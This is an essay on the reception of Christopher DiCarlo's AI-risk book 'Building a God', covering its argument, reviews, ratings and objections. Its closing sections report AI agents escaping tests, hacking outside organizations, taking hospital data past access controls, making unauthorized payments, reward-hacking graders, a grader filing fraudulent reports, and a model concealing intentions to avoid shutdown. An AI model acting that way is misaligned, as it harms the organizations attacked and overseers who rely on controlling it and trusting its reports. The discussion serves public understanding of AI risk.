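# The reception and criticism of Christopher DiCarlo's "Building a God"

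## What the book argues and what it asks for

*Building a God* is a book for general readers by the Canadian philosopher Christopher DiCarlo. Prometheus published it in January 2025 with the subtitle *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It*. DiCarlo argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence and that nobody knows whether people will be able to control it when it does. He concludes that an international body should oversee its development. This account is based on interviews in which he explains the argument at length and on the publisher's description on NetGalley, a site where reviewers request advance copies (*Building a God*, 2025).

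DiCarlo came to the subject from critical thinking, the teaching of how to build arguments and spot bad ones. His earlier books include *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass* and *So You Think You Can Think*. He is now a senior researcher and ethicist at Convergence Analysis, which works on AI risk and governance. Big Think's profile *Christopher DiCarlo* describes it as a UK-based think tank. He has also been active for years in Canadian humanism, the movement for ethics without religion. According to the notes for commentator Andrew Keen's podcast Keen On, he has a lifetime membership of Humanist Canada and has received an award as Canada's Humanist of the Year.

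### A plan from the 1990s

The idea behind the book is older than the current AI boom. Some months before the book was published, DiCarlo told Scott Douglas Jacobsen of the Good Men Project, an online magazine, about a scheme from the 1990s called the OSTOK Project. He wanted to build an "inference machine", a computer better than people at drawing conclusions from available information. He reasoned that since people make telescopes to see far away and microscopes to see small things, they could also make a big brain for thinking. He wanted it to work on cancer, Alzheimer's disease and climate change.

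DiCarlo lacked the money and political backing to build such a machine. But he assumed that somebody would eventually build one, so he drafted an accord, meant for the United Nations or some independent organization, on how the world should handle such computing power. He then went back to critical thinking and expected to stay there, until OpenAI's ChatGPT convinced him that a very powerful form of AI was more like four years away than forty.

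### Two parts of three chapters

The first half of the book is informational. DiCarlo told Jacobsen that its three chapters cover the history, benefits and harms of AI. The publisher lists benefits in healthcare, education, manufacturing and sustainability. The harms include disinformation, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), the manipulation of public opinion, and the difficulty of finding out how AI models work.

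The second half has three chapters on what readers can do. According to the table of contents on Perlego, an e-book library, the halves are titled "AI and What We Should Know about It" and "AI and What We Can Do about It", and the book also has appendixes and a glossary.

Chapter four, which opens the second half, draws on DiCarlo's older work. He teaches an ABC of critical thinking: A is for argument, or whether the premises support the conclusion; B is for biases, both the reader's own and other people's; and C is for context, the background against which somebody makes a claim. He then turns to ethical theory, so that a reader who thinks some use of AI is wrong can say on what grounds. One might follow the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and seek the greatest good of the greatest number, or reply that people have rights and dignity and that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit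 of others. DiCarlo also covers virtue ethics, with its golden mean between extremes, and the golden rule, some version of which he finds in every religion. Readers are then meant to work out for themselves whether what is happening in AI is good or bad.

Judging by the publisher's description, the rest of the second half covers how far AI regulation has progressed worldwide, what obstacles it faces, and which policies DiCarlo would add.

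### The argument, step by step

DiCarlo calls most existing AI "narrow" because each system does only the job it was programmed to do. His example is a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which will never announce that it would rather be an accountant. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In interviews, DiCarlo sometimes says AGI when he is clearly describing superintelligence.

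Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend and value. Containment, which DiCarlo also calls "boxing," means isolating a system from the outside world so that it cannot do harm there.

He does not number his premises, but they come out in roughly this order:

1. Superintelligence is a matter of when, not if.
2. Companies and states are racing to build it.
3. Nobody knows whether anyone can align, control or contain it.
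4. Even a 5% chance of catastrophe demands precaution.
5. So binding international oversight must come first.

DiCarlo bases his claim that superintelligence is coming mostly on AI's track record. People said that a computer would never play chess well, then that it would never win at *Jeopardy!*, then that Go was too hard, and each time they were wrong. He grants that AI has been through "summers" of great promise and decade-long "winters" of disappointment, but he thinks the present summer has not yet peaked. When he spoke to Jacobsen in 2024, he put the common estimate for AGI at two to ten years, or between 2026 and 2034. He treats the date as less important than the direction, citing the writer Sam Harris for the view that even a fifty-year wait would not change where things are heading.

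*Building a God* argues that AI will reach AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data. A listing by the bookseller Tomlinsons includes a similar condition, calling AGI inevitable "given enough computing power, data, and time". DiCarlo does not commit to one route to AGI. One camp thinks that scale alone will be enough. Another holds that a machine needs a body, and the experience of moving around in it, before it can think like a person. A third expects many separate systems that pool what each one learns, like the Borg in *Star Trek*.

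Getting from AGI to superintelligence takes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI designs a better one, which then does the same. DiCarlo's term for this is "technoselection", and he explains it with giraffes. A giraffe that cannot reach the leaves cannot decide to have calves with longer necks, and natural selection takes generations to lengthen them. Breeders can pick the traits they like, but they need time too. A machine could choose its improvements directly and make them at once. He calls the sudden jump that might follow "foom", a term borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for extreme pessimism about AI. DiCarlo doubts that anyone would see it coming in time to stop it.

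DiCarlo describes a race that involves OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as government defence agencies, all driven by fear of China. Profit is also a motive. West Hill United's *Building a God*, the notice for a talk he gave at the Toronto congregation in 2024, describes the prize as "wealth and riches beyond imagination". DiCarlo also blames curiosity, the same drive that produces discoveries and inventions. He suspects that the people in charge each believe they can control what they make. Speaking to Jacobsen, he compares them to people who have King Kong in chains and tell everyone not to worry.

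Throughout the interview, DiCarlo says that "nobody knows" whether developers have the machine under control. He presents the hope for safety as a series of fallbacks. Ideally, developers align the machine so that it cooperates with human values. If they can't, perhaps they can control it and stop it from doing damage, either on its own or on someone's orders. If that fails too, perhaps they can at least contain it after it escapes.

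Alignment is difficult because a machine can follow an instruction exactly and still do something terrible. DiCarlo uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. When the raw material runs short, the AI identifies human bodies as another source. His other example is from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Rick tells his spaceship to keep his granddaughter Summer safe, and the ship kills a man who bangs on it. Summer objects, so it paralyses the next one. DiCarlo also worries that a machine that became conscious of its own situation might not let anyone switch it off. Even a perfectly obedient machine would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He suggests that North Korea could ask one how to shut down another country's electricity grid.

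DiCarlo told Jacobsen that estimates of the chance of AI harming humankind run from 5 to 20%, but he did not say whose estimates these were. "Harm to humankind" is also a looser term than existential risk, which he says his colleagues work on and which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He argues that people should take even a 5% chance seriously and try to push it towards zero, because there would be no second chance if a system escaped, as it would already be too far ahead of human thinking for anyone to catch it.

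DiCarlo wants to take a position between Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone and would shut down its development, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees nothing to fear. He calls himself a realist and says he wants AI's benefits as much as anyone does.

Companies and governments will not slow down while they think a rival is gaining on them, so DiCarlo turns to oversight by an authority above them all. He grants that the world brought nuclear weapons under some control, but he thinks AI is different because a nuclear weapon lies dormant until somebody uses it. According to the Keen On notes, he considers AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it could destroy humanity without a human decision.

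These steps combine forecasts, claims about the present and moral claims. The arrival of superintelligence and the 5% figure are forecasts. DiCarlo's claims about the present are that companies and states are racing and that nobody yet knows how to control the result. The call for precaution is a moral claim. Somebody could accept the 5% figure and still think the benefits worth the risk, so DiCarlo needs a judgement about how much risk it is right to take with other people's lives. He also makes the moral claim that the public has a right to know about the risk and have a say in it. The call for oversight is moral too, but it depends on a forecast that states could set up such a body in time and that it would work.

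### The god in the title

DiCarlo is a humanist and uses "god" as a metaphor. He told Jacobsen that in the old story, gods existed first and gave people rules they had to live by, whereas now people are making the god and have to write the rules for it.

The comparison is partly about power. DiCarlo thinks of a genius as someone who sees connections others have missed, and a superintelligent machine would do this on a scale no person could follow. He says its abilities would look like magic, alluding to Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology, and asks whether humans are ready to be number two.

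The other part is about what moral code the makers should give a superintelligent machine so that it does not turn "vengeful" or conclude that humans are a quaint leftover from the past. Publishers Weekly's review of *Building a God* quotes the book's central question, which is how to build such a machine "that only helps us and can never harm us". DiCarlo thinks two codes are needed, one for the people who develop AI and one for the AI. He suggests the golden rule as a possible basis for both, reasoning that the machine would not want to come to harm and so should not harm others. He does not claim to know that the machine would follow it. According to the Keen On notes, he also warns that such systems might one day develop ethical frameworks of their own.

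DiCarlo extends the god metaphor to a possible safer alternative, "AGI angels". Developers could build each angel to do one job, such as planning the best trip to California, with no capacity to do or want anything else. He also acknowledges the objection that somebody will eventually want to join the angels together, because people would rather have one god that does everything.

### Registration, inspection, punishment

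Most of what DiCarlo asks for comes from the accord he drafted in the 1990s. All developers would register their projects, to make clear who is building what and where. They would work openly and be accountable for what they do. A body with the power to punish could, in his phrase, "pull the plug" if a company or a country went too far too fast.

It is less clear what sort of body DiCarlo wants. In its description of the book, the publisher asks whether the UN should develop a charter or accord for all its member states to sign, or whether governments should create something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear activity. Podcast hosts who have interviewed DiCarlo present the idea more firmly. In the Keen On notes, he calls for oversight bodies similar to the IAEA, while Mitch Joel, in *Christopher DiCarlo on AI Ethics and the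 Hope We Get It Right*, sums up the proposal as "Geneva Conventions" for AI or an IAEA for algorithms. These models differ, since the Geneva Conventions are treaties that set rules for the conduct of war and the IAEA is a standing organization with inspectors. DiCarlo's accord would need elements of both, as well as penalties.

DiCarlo is unsure how far the nuclear model applies to AI. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium around the world, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which Nvidia designs and Taiwan manufactures. On whether governments could control AI by controlling who gets the chips, he told Jacobsen, "Maybe yes, maybe no"; there may be ways around it. He also hopes for technical guardrails that an AI cannot get past, and one team at Convergence Analysis looks for them by working through scenarios of what could go wrong. He mentions another suggestion, which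 he credits to the researcher Eric Drexler among others, that people should use the smartest AI they have to help with the problem.

DiCarlo thinks that governments focus on bias, misinformation and job losses and give too little attention to existential risk, and that most people have no idea what is under way. He estimates that only about 400 people in his line of work are trying to tell them. He argues that if a company lost control of its machine and power grids started to fail, people everywhere would want to know why nobody had asked them first. He therefore wants citizens to understand the subject and vote for politicians who do too, and he describes his own job as banging a gong as loudly as he can. He and his colleagues were also hoping to recruit Keanu Reeves, the star of *The Matrix*, as a spokesman.

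## Who reviewed, recommended and read the book

DiCarlo wrote *Building a God* for people who know little about AI, and he wanted its warning to reach as many of them as possible. Searches turned up only two reviews, a few dozen reader ratings and half a dozen written comments from readers. The book has done better with people who draw up reading lists, invite speakers and host podcasts, but they can recommend a book or host its author without finishing the book or criticising it.

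### The trade review and its complaints

Booksellers and librarians use Publishers Weekly to decide what to order. According to the online bookseller Past Forward, its review came out on November 4, 2024, eleven weeks before the book. The review is a single unsigned paragraph of about 200 words, as is normal for a trade review. The reviewer calls the book a "scattered treatise" and concludes that it "doesn't stand out" in a crowded field.

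The reviewer disputes some of DiCarlo's claims, but bases much of the verdict on how the book is organized. The reviewer complains that DiCarlo gets "bogged down in granular tangents" just when he should be explaining how to avoid a disaster. The main example is a chapter's worth of basic ethics and critical thinking, with sections on cultural relativism, religion and morality, and the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The reviewer thinks AI almost disappears from the discussion there. The reviewer also singles out DiCarlo's statement that an argument needs "at least one premise supporting a conclusion". This is true, but it is introductory logic and seems out of place halfway through a book about superintelligence.

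The reviewer's other complaint about form is that DiCarlo quotes too much. The reviewer found long block quotations on nearly every page and thought they made the book feel like "a collection of other authors' thoughts". Quoting seems to be a habit of his. He quotes Sam Harris, Arthur C. Clarke and Donald Rumsfeld in the interview with Jacobsen, and he began a talk in Santa Barbara with a line from the mathematician Irving John Good and another from *Jurassic Park*. This probably works better in a lecture than in a book. Beginners may be glad to read the researchers' own words, but anyone who has already read them will want to know what DiCarlo has to add.

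DiCarlo came closest to a reply before the review appeared, when he told Jacobsen that the chapter equips readers to judge AI for themselves. He also thinks that schools have failed to teach critical thinking. He has lobbied for years to get it into Ontario's classrooms, which he calls the toughest thing in his career, and the effort has produced a few pilot projects. If people leave school without having learned to analyze an argument, a book that asks them to judge AI may have to teach them how.

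This explains reasonably well why the chapter exists, but it does less to answer the reviewer's complaint that AI is absent from the lesson itself. DiCarlo could have taught the same skills using only AI examples. For instance, he could have taken a chief executive's assurance that the company has its models under control and asked what the premises are and what the executive stands to gain if people believe it. The section topics the reviewer lists suggest he did less of this than he could have.

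Somebody who reviews AI books for the trade is likely to find an introduction to ethics tedious, and is not the reader DiCarlo had in mind. But only somebody who knows the competing books can judge that this one "doesn't stand out", and that judgement matters most to a librarian who has money for only one or two books on AI.

### Other reviews

Carl Lee Tolbert wrote the second review, *Book Review: Building a God* (2025), for The Journal of Values-Based Leadership. Tolbert had reviewed a management book, *Scaling People*, for the same journal two years earlier.

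Searches found no reviews in four publications that librarians consult (Kirkus Reviews, Library Journal, Booklist and Choice) or in Humanist Perspectives, a Canadian magazine that has published an article by DiCarlo on misinformation. General searches for the book's title found nothing from Canadian newspapers or from Free Inquiry, an American secular humanist magazine. This is weaker evidence, because searching each publication might still find something. Past Forward's record of the book cites only one review, from Publishers Weekly.

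Editors receive far more books than they can cover and often pass over good ones, so the shortage of reviews doesn't mean the book is bad. But it does make one anonymous paragraph more prominent than it would be alongside five or six others.

### What readers thought

On Goodreads, a site where members rate and discuss books, 29 people had rated the book by May 2026. Eight of them gave it five stars, thirteen gave it four, six gave it three and two gave it two. Nobody gave it one. The average is

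(8 × 5 + 13 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 2 × 2) ÷ 29 = 114 ÷ 29 ≈ 3.9.

Most of the people who rated the book liked it, but the average rests on only 29 ratings. Five more one-star ratings would lower it to 3.5. Even if the 29 raters were a random sample of the book's readers, the margin of error would be about a third of a star in either direction. They are not a random sample, because they chose to read a book about the dangers of AI and then chose to rate it, and at least one of them had a free advance copy. Readers who gave up partway through may never have rated it.

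The written comments are more useful than the average rating because readers give reasons in them. Goodreads has five, the longest by Jamie Speka, who posted it ten days after publication. Speka took off one star for the critical-thinking theory, which Speka said "distracts from the argument on AI ethics". Speka granted that the theory could help citizens and policymakers argue for regulation, but thought it was in the wrong place. The trade reviewer made the same complaint, but Speka liked the book much more, which makes the complaint harder to attribute to a professional reviewer's jadedness.

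Speka also complains about the book's organization. DiCarlo returns to the same points so often that Speka kept going back to the notes on earlier chapters to add DiCarlo's later remarks. This fits the description "scattered". None of the five mentions the block quotations.

In other ways, Speka is close to the reader DiCarlo hoped for. The detour irritated Speka, but the book still helped Speka see how serious a threat AI is becoming. Speka's main conclusion is that people everywhere need to learn about the risks so that policymakers pay attention. One reader's reaction cannot show how often the book has this effect.

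The others disagree about how demanding the book is. Brandi, who describes herself as a beginner, found it informative and "more in depth". Vladislava Karelina had expected "something more" and wanted the technical detail of the early pages to continue, though she still thought the book worth reading for everyone. A reader who posted in January 2026 could not imagine a better book on the subject and said it starts entertaining and then becomes "very scholarly". Wendy called it articulate and liked the practical suggestions in the last chapter. Much of the disagreement probably reflects what each reader already knew, since the book explains both what AI is and what an argument is.

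NetGalley adds little, as only six members had rated the advance copy there and two had left comments. One comment is Brandi's again, so a count across the two sites would include her twice. The other is mostly a summary by Harish P, who calls DiCarlo a "renowned ethicist", the phrase that also begins the publisher's description.

In April 2026, *Building a God* had 27 ratings on Goodreads, and about twelve times as many members (334) had marked it as a book they wanted to read. Marking a book takes little effort, so this gap doesn't reflect badly on the book. But the gap is relevant to its best-known endorsement.

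### "Top of McKinsey's list"

A promotional page for DiCarlo, which lists BrightSight Speakers as his exclusive agency, describes the book as "Named to top of McKinsey's list for 2025". A casual reader might think that experts at McKinsey, one of the world's largest management consultancies, had compared the year's books and put this one first.

McKinsey's publishing arm asks business leaders, editors, academics and others for book recommendations every year. The 2025 edition, *What to read next*, has more than 90 titles from 47 contributors. One of them, María Eugenia del Castillo Cabrera, recommended *Building a God*. She was an ambassador in the office of the Dominican Republic's vice president, working on sustainable investment. McKinsey's published lists don't include a reason for her choice, and she may not have read the book, because McKinsey invites contributors to name either books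 that have resonated with them or "ones they can't wait to read". McKinsey also states that the contributors' opinions are their own and that it does not endorse them.

The word "top" probably comes from a second list. In 2025, for the first time, people with a free McKinsey account could mark each title as one they had read or wanted to read. McKinsey then published the 12 books with the most "want to read" clicks. *Building a God* is seventh on the page, but McKinsey gives no totals and does not say whether the order is a ranking.

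The book drew more "want to read" clicks than most of the 90-odd titles. Those clicks came from people who had not read it. They had seen a title, a subtitle and perhaps the name of the person recommending it, and *Building a God: The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It* is a good title for attracting such readers. Those who had finished the book had a different box to tick, so the clicks are evidence about the appeal of the cover and the subject, not about whether anyone enjoyed the book.

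The book's subject may explain much of its appeal to McKinsey's account holders. Four of the twelve books are about AI or the chips it runs on, including *The AI Con* by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, which is, according to its subtitle, about how to fight "Big Tech's hype". The account holders evidently wanted to read about AI and were willing to read writers who see it very differently.

McKinsey later included the book in two more features. *9 standout books on AI and tech* lists it among nine titles that McKinsey calls "must-read". The other feature pairs ten books with McKinsey podcasts, and matches DiCarlo's with an episode on technology and productivity. The praise is warmer here, but it covers every book in each feature, and neither feature assesses DiCarlo's. Both are based on the ambassador's earlier recommendation. At least one reader found the book through McKinsey, according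 to her Goodreads review. This was Karelina, the reader who had expected something more.

A search found no endorsements of the book from well-known people, though the printed jacket may carry some that never appeared in online listings. NetGalley's page for the advance copy has only the publisher's description, as does the section for descriptions and reviews in a record from the bookseller Complete Book. Phrases such as "essential guide" and "incisive and cogent meditation", which are repeated across bookselling sites, are the publisher's own.

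### Humanist groups

Humanists, who already knew DiCarlo, welcomed him more warmly than the trade press did. The Halton Peel Humanist Community, which meets in Mississauga, near Toronto, was delighted to "welcome back our honored friend" for a talk on the book and a signing afterwards. The organizers acknowledge that ChatGPT helped to write the invitation, so its adjectives are weak evidence of their enthusiasm. West Hill United in Toronto had also welcomed him back, four months before the book went on sale. Humanist Ottawa advertised an "eye-opening talk" at the city's central library, based on his "provocative new book".

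In November 2025 DiCarlo was due to speak in Kitchener, Ontario, at a conference that the Centre for Inquiry Canada announced on behalf of the Society of Freethinkers. He is an expert adviser to the Centre. His talk shared the book's title, and the programme, published by Secular Connexion, advertised his "signature blend of accessible philosophy, scientific insight, ethical urgency, and humour". The other speakers' subjects included assisted dying and Indigenous treaty rights.

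Organizers wrote these invitations to attract an audience. An organizer can book a speaker because he is entertaining, because members have been asking about ChatGPT or because everyone enjoyed his talk last year, without judging whether his book is well argued. A reviewer has to make that judgment and be free to say that the book is poor, which is hard to say about an honoured friend who has come to sign copies. The events do show that DiCarlo had a ready-made audience in organized humanism and that several groups thought AI risk was a subject for them.

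The fullest account of how an audience received DiCarlo is Robert Bernstein's report on a talk in California for Edhat, a local news site. The Humanist Society of Santa Barbara and the Freethought Society jointly sponsored the talk. DiCarlo spoke for about 90 minutes and went through ten benefits and ten harms of AI. He described a call in which someone used a fake of his son's voice to report a traffic accident, until DiCarlo grew suspicious and asked the caller for his middle name. He ended with things people could do, such as reading about new developments, talking to relatives and politicians, and voting strategically.

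Bernstein is sympathetic and mostly reports what DiCarlo said, adding a few recollections of his own. The questions he records were largely practical. One person asked what a child should study, and DiCarlo suggested a trade or nursing. Another asked about the concentration of wealth. Only one questioner challenged the argument itself, asking whether a superintelligent machine might turn out to be cooperative. DiCarlo answered that nobody has any idea.

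In the comments under the article, one reader called it a good survey but found it hard to tell how much of the talk about AI is speculation meant to attract clicks or stir up anger and fear. The reader put threats to human survival in the "fear/anger-mongering category", but accepted that AI has serious dangers and enormous possible benefits.

A reply that appears to be from Bernstein concedes some of this. As a teenager he spent time at MIT's AI laboratories, where leading researchers predicted that general intelligence was coming soon, but their whole approach proved to be a dead end. He does not think current systems understand anything, but he expects AI to bring radical change very soon, and says that for about 25 years it has been his only real hope of rescue from the mess humans have made. The exchange is more candid than the invitations, but both were responding to a talk, and neither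 mentions having read the book.

### Two podcast hosts

Podcast hosts are in much the same position as the humanist groups, since they need guests and guests need publicity. Joel introduces DiCarlo as a "clear-eyed voice" in a world rushing towards techno-utopianism and calls the book's approach "sobering yet practical", but he uses "essential listening" to praise his own episode. Judging by the chapter markers, they spend about two and a half minutes of the hour-long conversation on scepticism and a possible tech bubble.

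Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On, was less enthusiastic, although Keen has written books critical of the internet since *The Cult of the Amateur* and DiCarlo distrusts technology companies. The podcast's notes put DiCarlo among "so many other self-styled ethicists" who say that AI urgently needs guardrails.

"Self-styled" is unfair to DiCarlo because it suggests that he awarded himself the title. He has taught at universities and is ethics chair for the Canadian Mental Health Association, as the same notes mention one paragraph later. The phrase "so many other" is more damaging. Plenty of people were already calling for guardrails by January 2025, so a new book making the same call needed to offer something the others lacked, and Publishers Weekly's reviewer did not find it.

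## Objections to the book's claims and proposals

The Publishers Weekly reviewer dislikes how the book is organized and also objects that DiCarlo exaggerates the danger, doesn't explain how it would come about, and offers nothing better than the proposals he criticizes. The reviewer gives each objection a sentence at most, so most of the arguments for and against have to come from other sources. A fourth objection, that the IAEA is a poor model for overseeing AI, applies to anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI, and DiCarlo raises part of it himself.

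### Ranking AI above nuclear war

The reviewer writes that DiCarlo "hyperbolically" claims that controlling AI matters more than fighting climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger. DiCarlo does seem to believe this. He told Jacobsen that there is "no more important thing to worry about right now", and Bernstein reports that DiCarlo put AI above nuclear weapons and climate change in his Santa Barbara talk.

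Whether the claim is hyperbole depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A crude way to compare dangers is to multiply each one's probability by the number of people it would kill. Every number in this table is invented for illustration except the world's population, which is rounded to 8 billion.

| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone (high estimate) | 20% | 8 billion | 1.6 billion |
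| AI kills everyone (middle estimate) | 5% | 8 billion | 400 million |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 4 billion | 200 million |
| Climate change | 50% | 300 million | 150 million |
| Hunger | 100% | 100 million | 100 million |
| AI kills everyone (low estimate) | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |

On these numbers, AI is twice as great a danger as the next largest if the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%, but the smallest danger if it is 1%. It overtakes nuclear war at 2.5% (200 million ÷ 8 billion). The reviewer must think the probability is low, but gives no figure or reason.

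DiCarlo does give figures of 5 to 20%, but he describes them as what people "throw around" and as the result "when you take all the estimations, predictions, and forecasting". The range summarizes opinions, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to count, and the true probability could easily lie outside it. The figures also cover harm in general, not only extinction. If only one in five of the harmful outcomes killed everybody, the 5% would shrink to a 1% chance of extinction, which would put AI at the bottom of the table.

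DiCarlo has some good replies. The table counts only deaths, so it leaves out everyone who would have been born later and understates how bad extinction would be. The importance of working on a problem also depends on how much difference the work makes. If he is right that only about 400 people are trying to warn the public about AI, one more may achieve a lot. By the table's method, cutting the risk from 5% to 4% would count as saving 80 million lives, though an oversight body would save lives only if it reduced the risk.

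DiCarlo also argues that AI could solve the climate crisis and world hunger if people get it right, so controlling it should come before other problems. But someone who wants to end hunger quickly could use the same argument for building AI faster.

By September 2026, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio had told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" from AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). This makes DiCarlo's ranking look less eccentric, but it adds little to the case for a 5% chance of extinction, because DiCarlo had already named Bengio among the "doomsayers" in 2024. The word "hyperbolically" is unfair to somebody who believes in that 5% chance, but DiCarlo has not shown that anyone should believe in it.

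### Danger without consciousness

The reviewer also criticizes DiCarlo for suggesting that an AGI might "by means unspecified" gain consciousness and disobey its ethical programming. The criticism is fair on consciousness, because DiCarlo doesn't explain how a machine would become conscious, and he told Jacobsen that nobody has any idea whether it will.

But he doesn't need one, because he also describes machines that do harm by carrying out their orders, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker. In Santa Barbara he added the enchanted brooms in *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fetch water and which keep going until they cause a flood.

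The debate over whether AI could threaten humans began long before the book. In 2017 Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote that fears of an "evil" AI project human traits such as vengeance onto computers. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost's view that an AI without feelings could not want anything, let alone fight humans. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2017) replied that feelings are irrelevant. A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city, and a heat-seeking missile finds its target without emotion. People who build suburbs have nothing against ants, but they destroy ant colonies because they want the land for something else and are much more powerful.

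Shermer also cited the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker meant to reassure readers that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anybody. But his distinction also implies that intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it. Somebody has to supply the goal, and the paperclip story is about how easily a careless person could supply a terrible one.

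Torres's argument counters the idea that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a disaster is likely. Somebody could stop the bulldozer in Torres's example by removing the shoe, so the argument also requires a machine that nobody can stop. Torres, like DiCarlo, relies on recursive self-improvement to produce such a machine, but admits that no one really knows how probable that is.

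DiCarlo invited some of this criticism. He worries that a machine god might become "vengeful," so it is understandable that a reviewer thinks he is talking about a machine with feelings.

### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to carry out tasks. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one agent got around a government website's access controls and took 24 years of hospital bed data, and that another made a payment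 from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, and the model went ahead anyway.

Bengio has suggested that these models learn to cheat during training, when an automated grader scores their work. If a model cheats and the grader doesn't detect it, the cheating earns a reward and becomes more likely. This explanation doesn't involve consciousness, and it is the kind that the reviewer found missing from the book.

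The incidents are weaker evidence about machines with purposes of their own. Anthropic "saw no evidence" of a model pursuing its own goal in its three cases. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests. Older models kept hacking after finding evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

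Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), gives a more alarming account of the year's incidents, saying that agents "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyberattacks. This may be compatible with Anthropic's account, which covers only its own three cases, since an attack that nobody requested can still be a step towards completing an assigned task. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the milder interpretation, while Bengio was campaigning for action.

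Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this is not the chance that a model will misbehave when it can. In many of the runs there may have been no way out, and Anthropic had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

All this supports DiCarlo's claim that developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they want. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since people eventually discovered and investigated what these systems had done. But discovery can take months. In October, OpenAI added four June cases to its list, three of which it had not known about until August or September. If a company can overlook the misbehaviour of today's agents for two months, DiCarlo's fear that nobody would notice a far more capable system in time is easier to take seriously.

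The incidents also count against DiCarlo's claim in his Santa Barbara talk, as Bernstein reports it, that present-day AI is narrow and can't go beyond what people ask of it. Later in the talk, he said that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had concealed its intentions to avoid being shut down, and that this had happened with all large language models. This doesn't fit with his earlier claim, and the statement about all models is much too broad. Anthropic's best-known example came from a fictional scenario that its testers had designed to put the model under pressure.

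### How hypothetical is AGI?

When the reviewer called AGI "hypothetical" in November 2024, the word was accurate. It also suggested something remote, and that part has aged badly.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", brought its predictions forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In 2024 DiCarlo gave a range of two to ten years, so these dates are near its early end.

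Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI is already speeding up AI research, DiCarlo's "technoselection" has begun in a modest form, with people still in charge.

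The forecast relies heavily on one organization's estimate for one company, which the organization published in a hurry with a warning about possible modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. Such a large, recent error is a reason for caution about the new dates, although the model had predicted too little acceleration, not too much. The forecast is also about when AI will outperform experts, not whether it will obey them.

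### What to put in place of "human values"

The reviewer agrees with DiCarlo that plans to program "human values" into AI leave unclear who decides which values count and what it means to act on them. But the reviewer finds that DiCarlo offers no better alternative.

These questions also apply to his golden rule, which is a human value that somebody would have to choose and interpret. DiCarlo's case for it also assumes that a machine would object to being harmed. But a machine might not mind being damaged or copied, and it could then follow the rule while treating people horribly. Even a machine that understood the rule might not follow it. DiCarlo told the Santa Barbara audience that a superintelligence would bypass Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics "in an instant", and he doesn't explain why it wouldn't bypass the golden rule too.

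Containment avoids the argument about values because it is meant to work whatever the machine values. DiCarlo has favoured it since the 1990s, when he wrote an article for an engineering journal about keeping such a machine boxed. The laboratories' experience in 2026 suggests that he was right to want containment and to doubt that it would be enough. After the escapes, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. But people want AI agents to book flights and fix software, which agents can't do if they are sealed off.

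The "AGI angels", each built for one job, are harder to judge. A machine with only one job can still be dangerous, as the paperclip maker is. DiCarlo's trip planner would be safe because it can do nothing except plan trips. Developers have instead built general models that can do many jobs, much as he feared they would.

He also likes the idea of using early, less powerful AI to help write the rules. Drafting is fairly safe, because people can read the draft and throw it away. Relying on AI to enforce the rules is riskier. In the hospital-data case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's bad responses as correct, and in October 2026 another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

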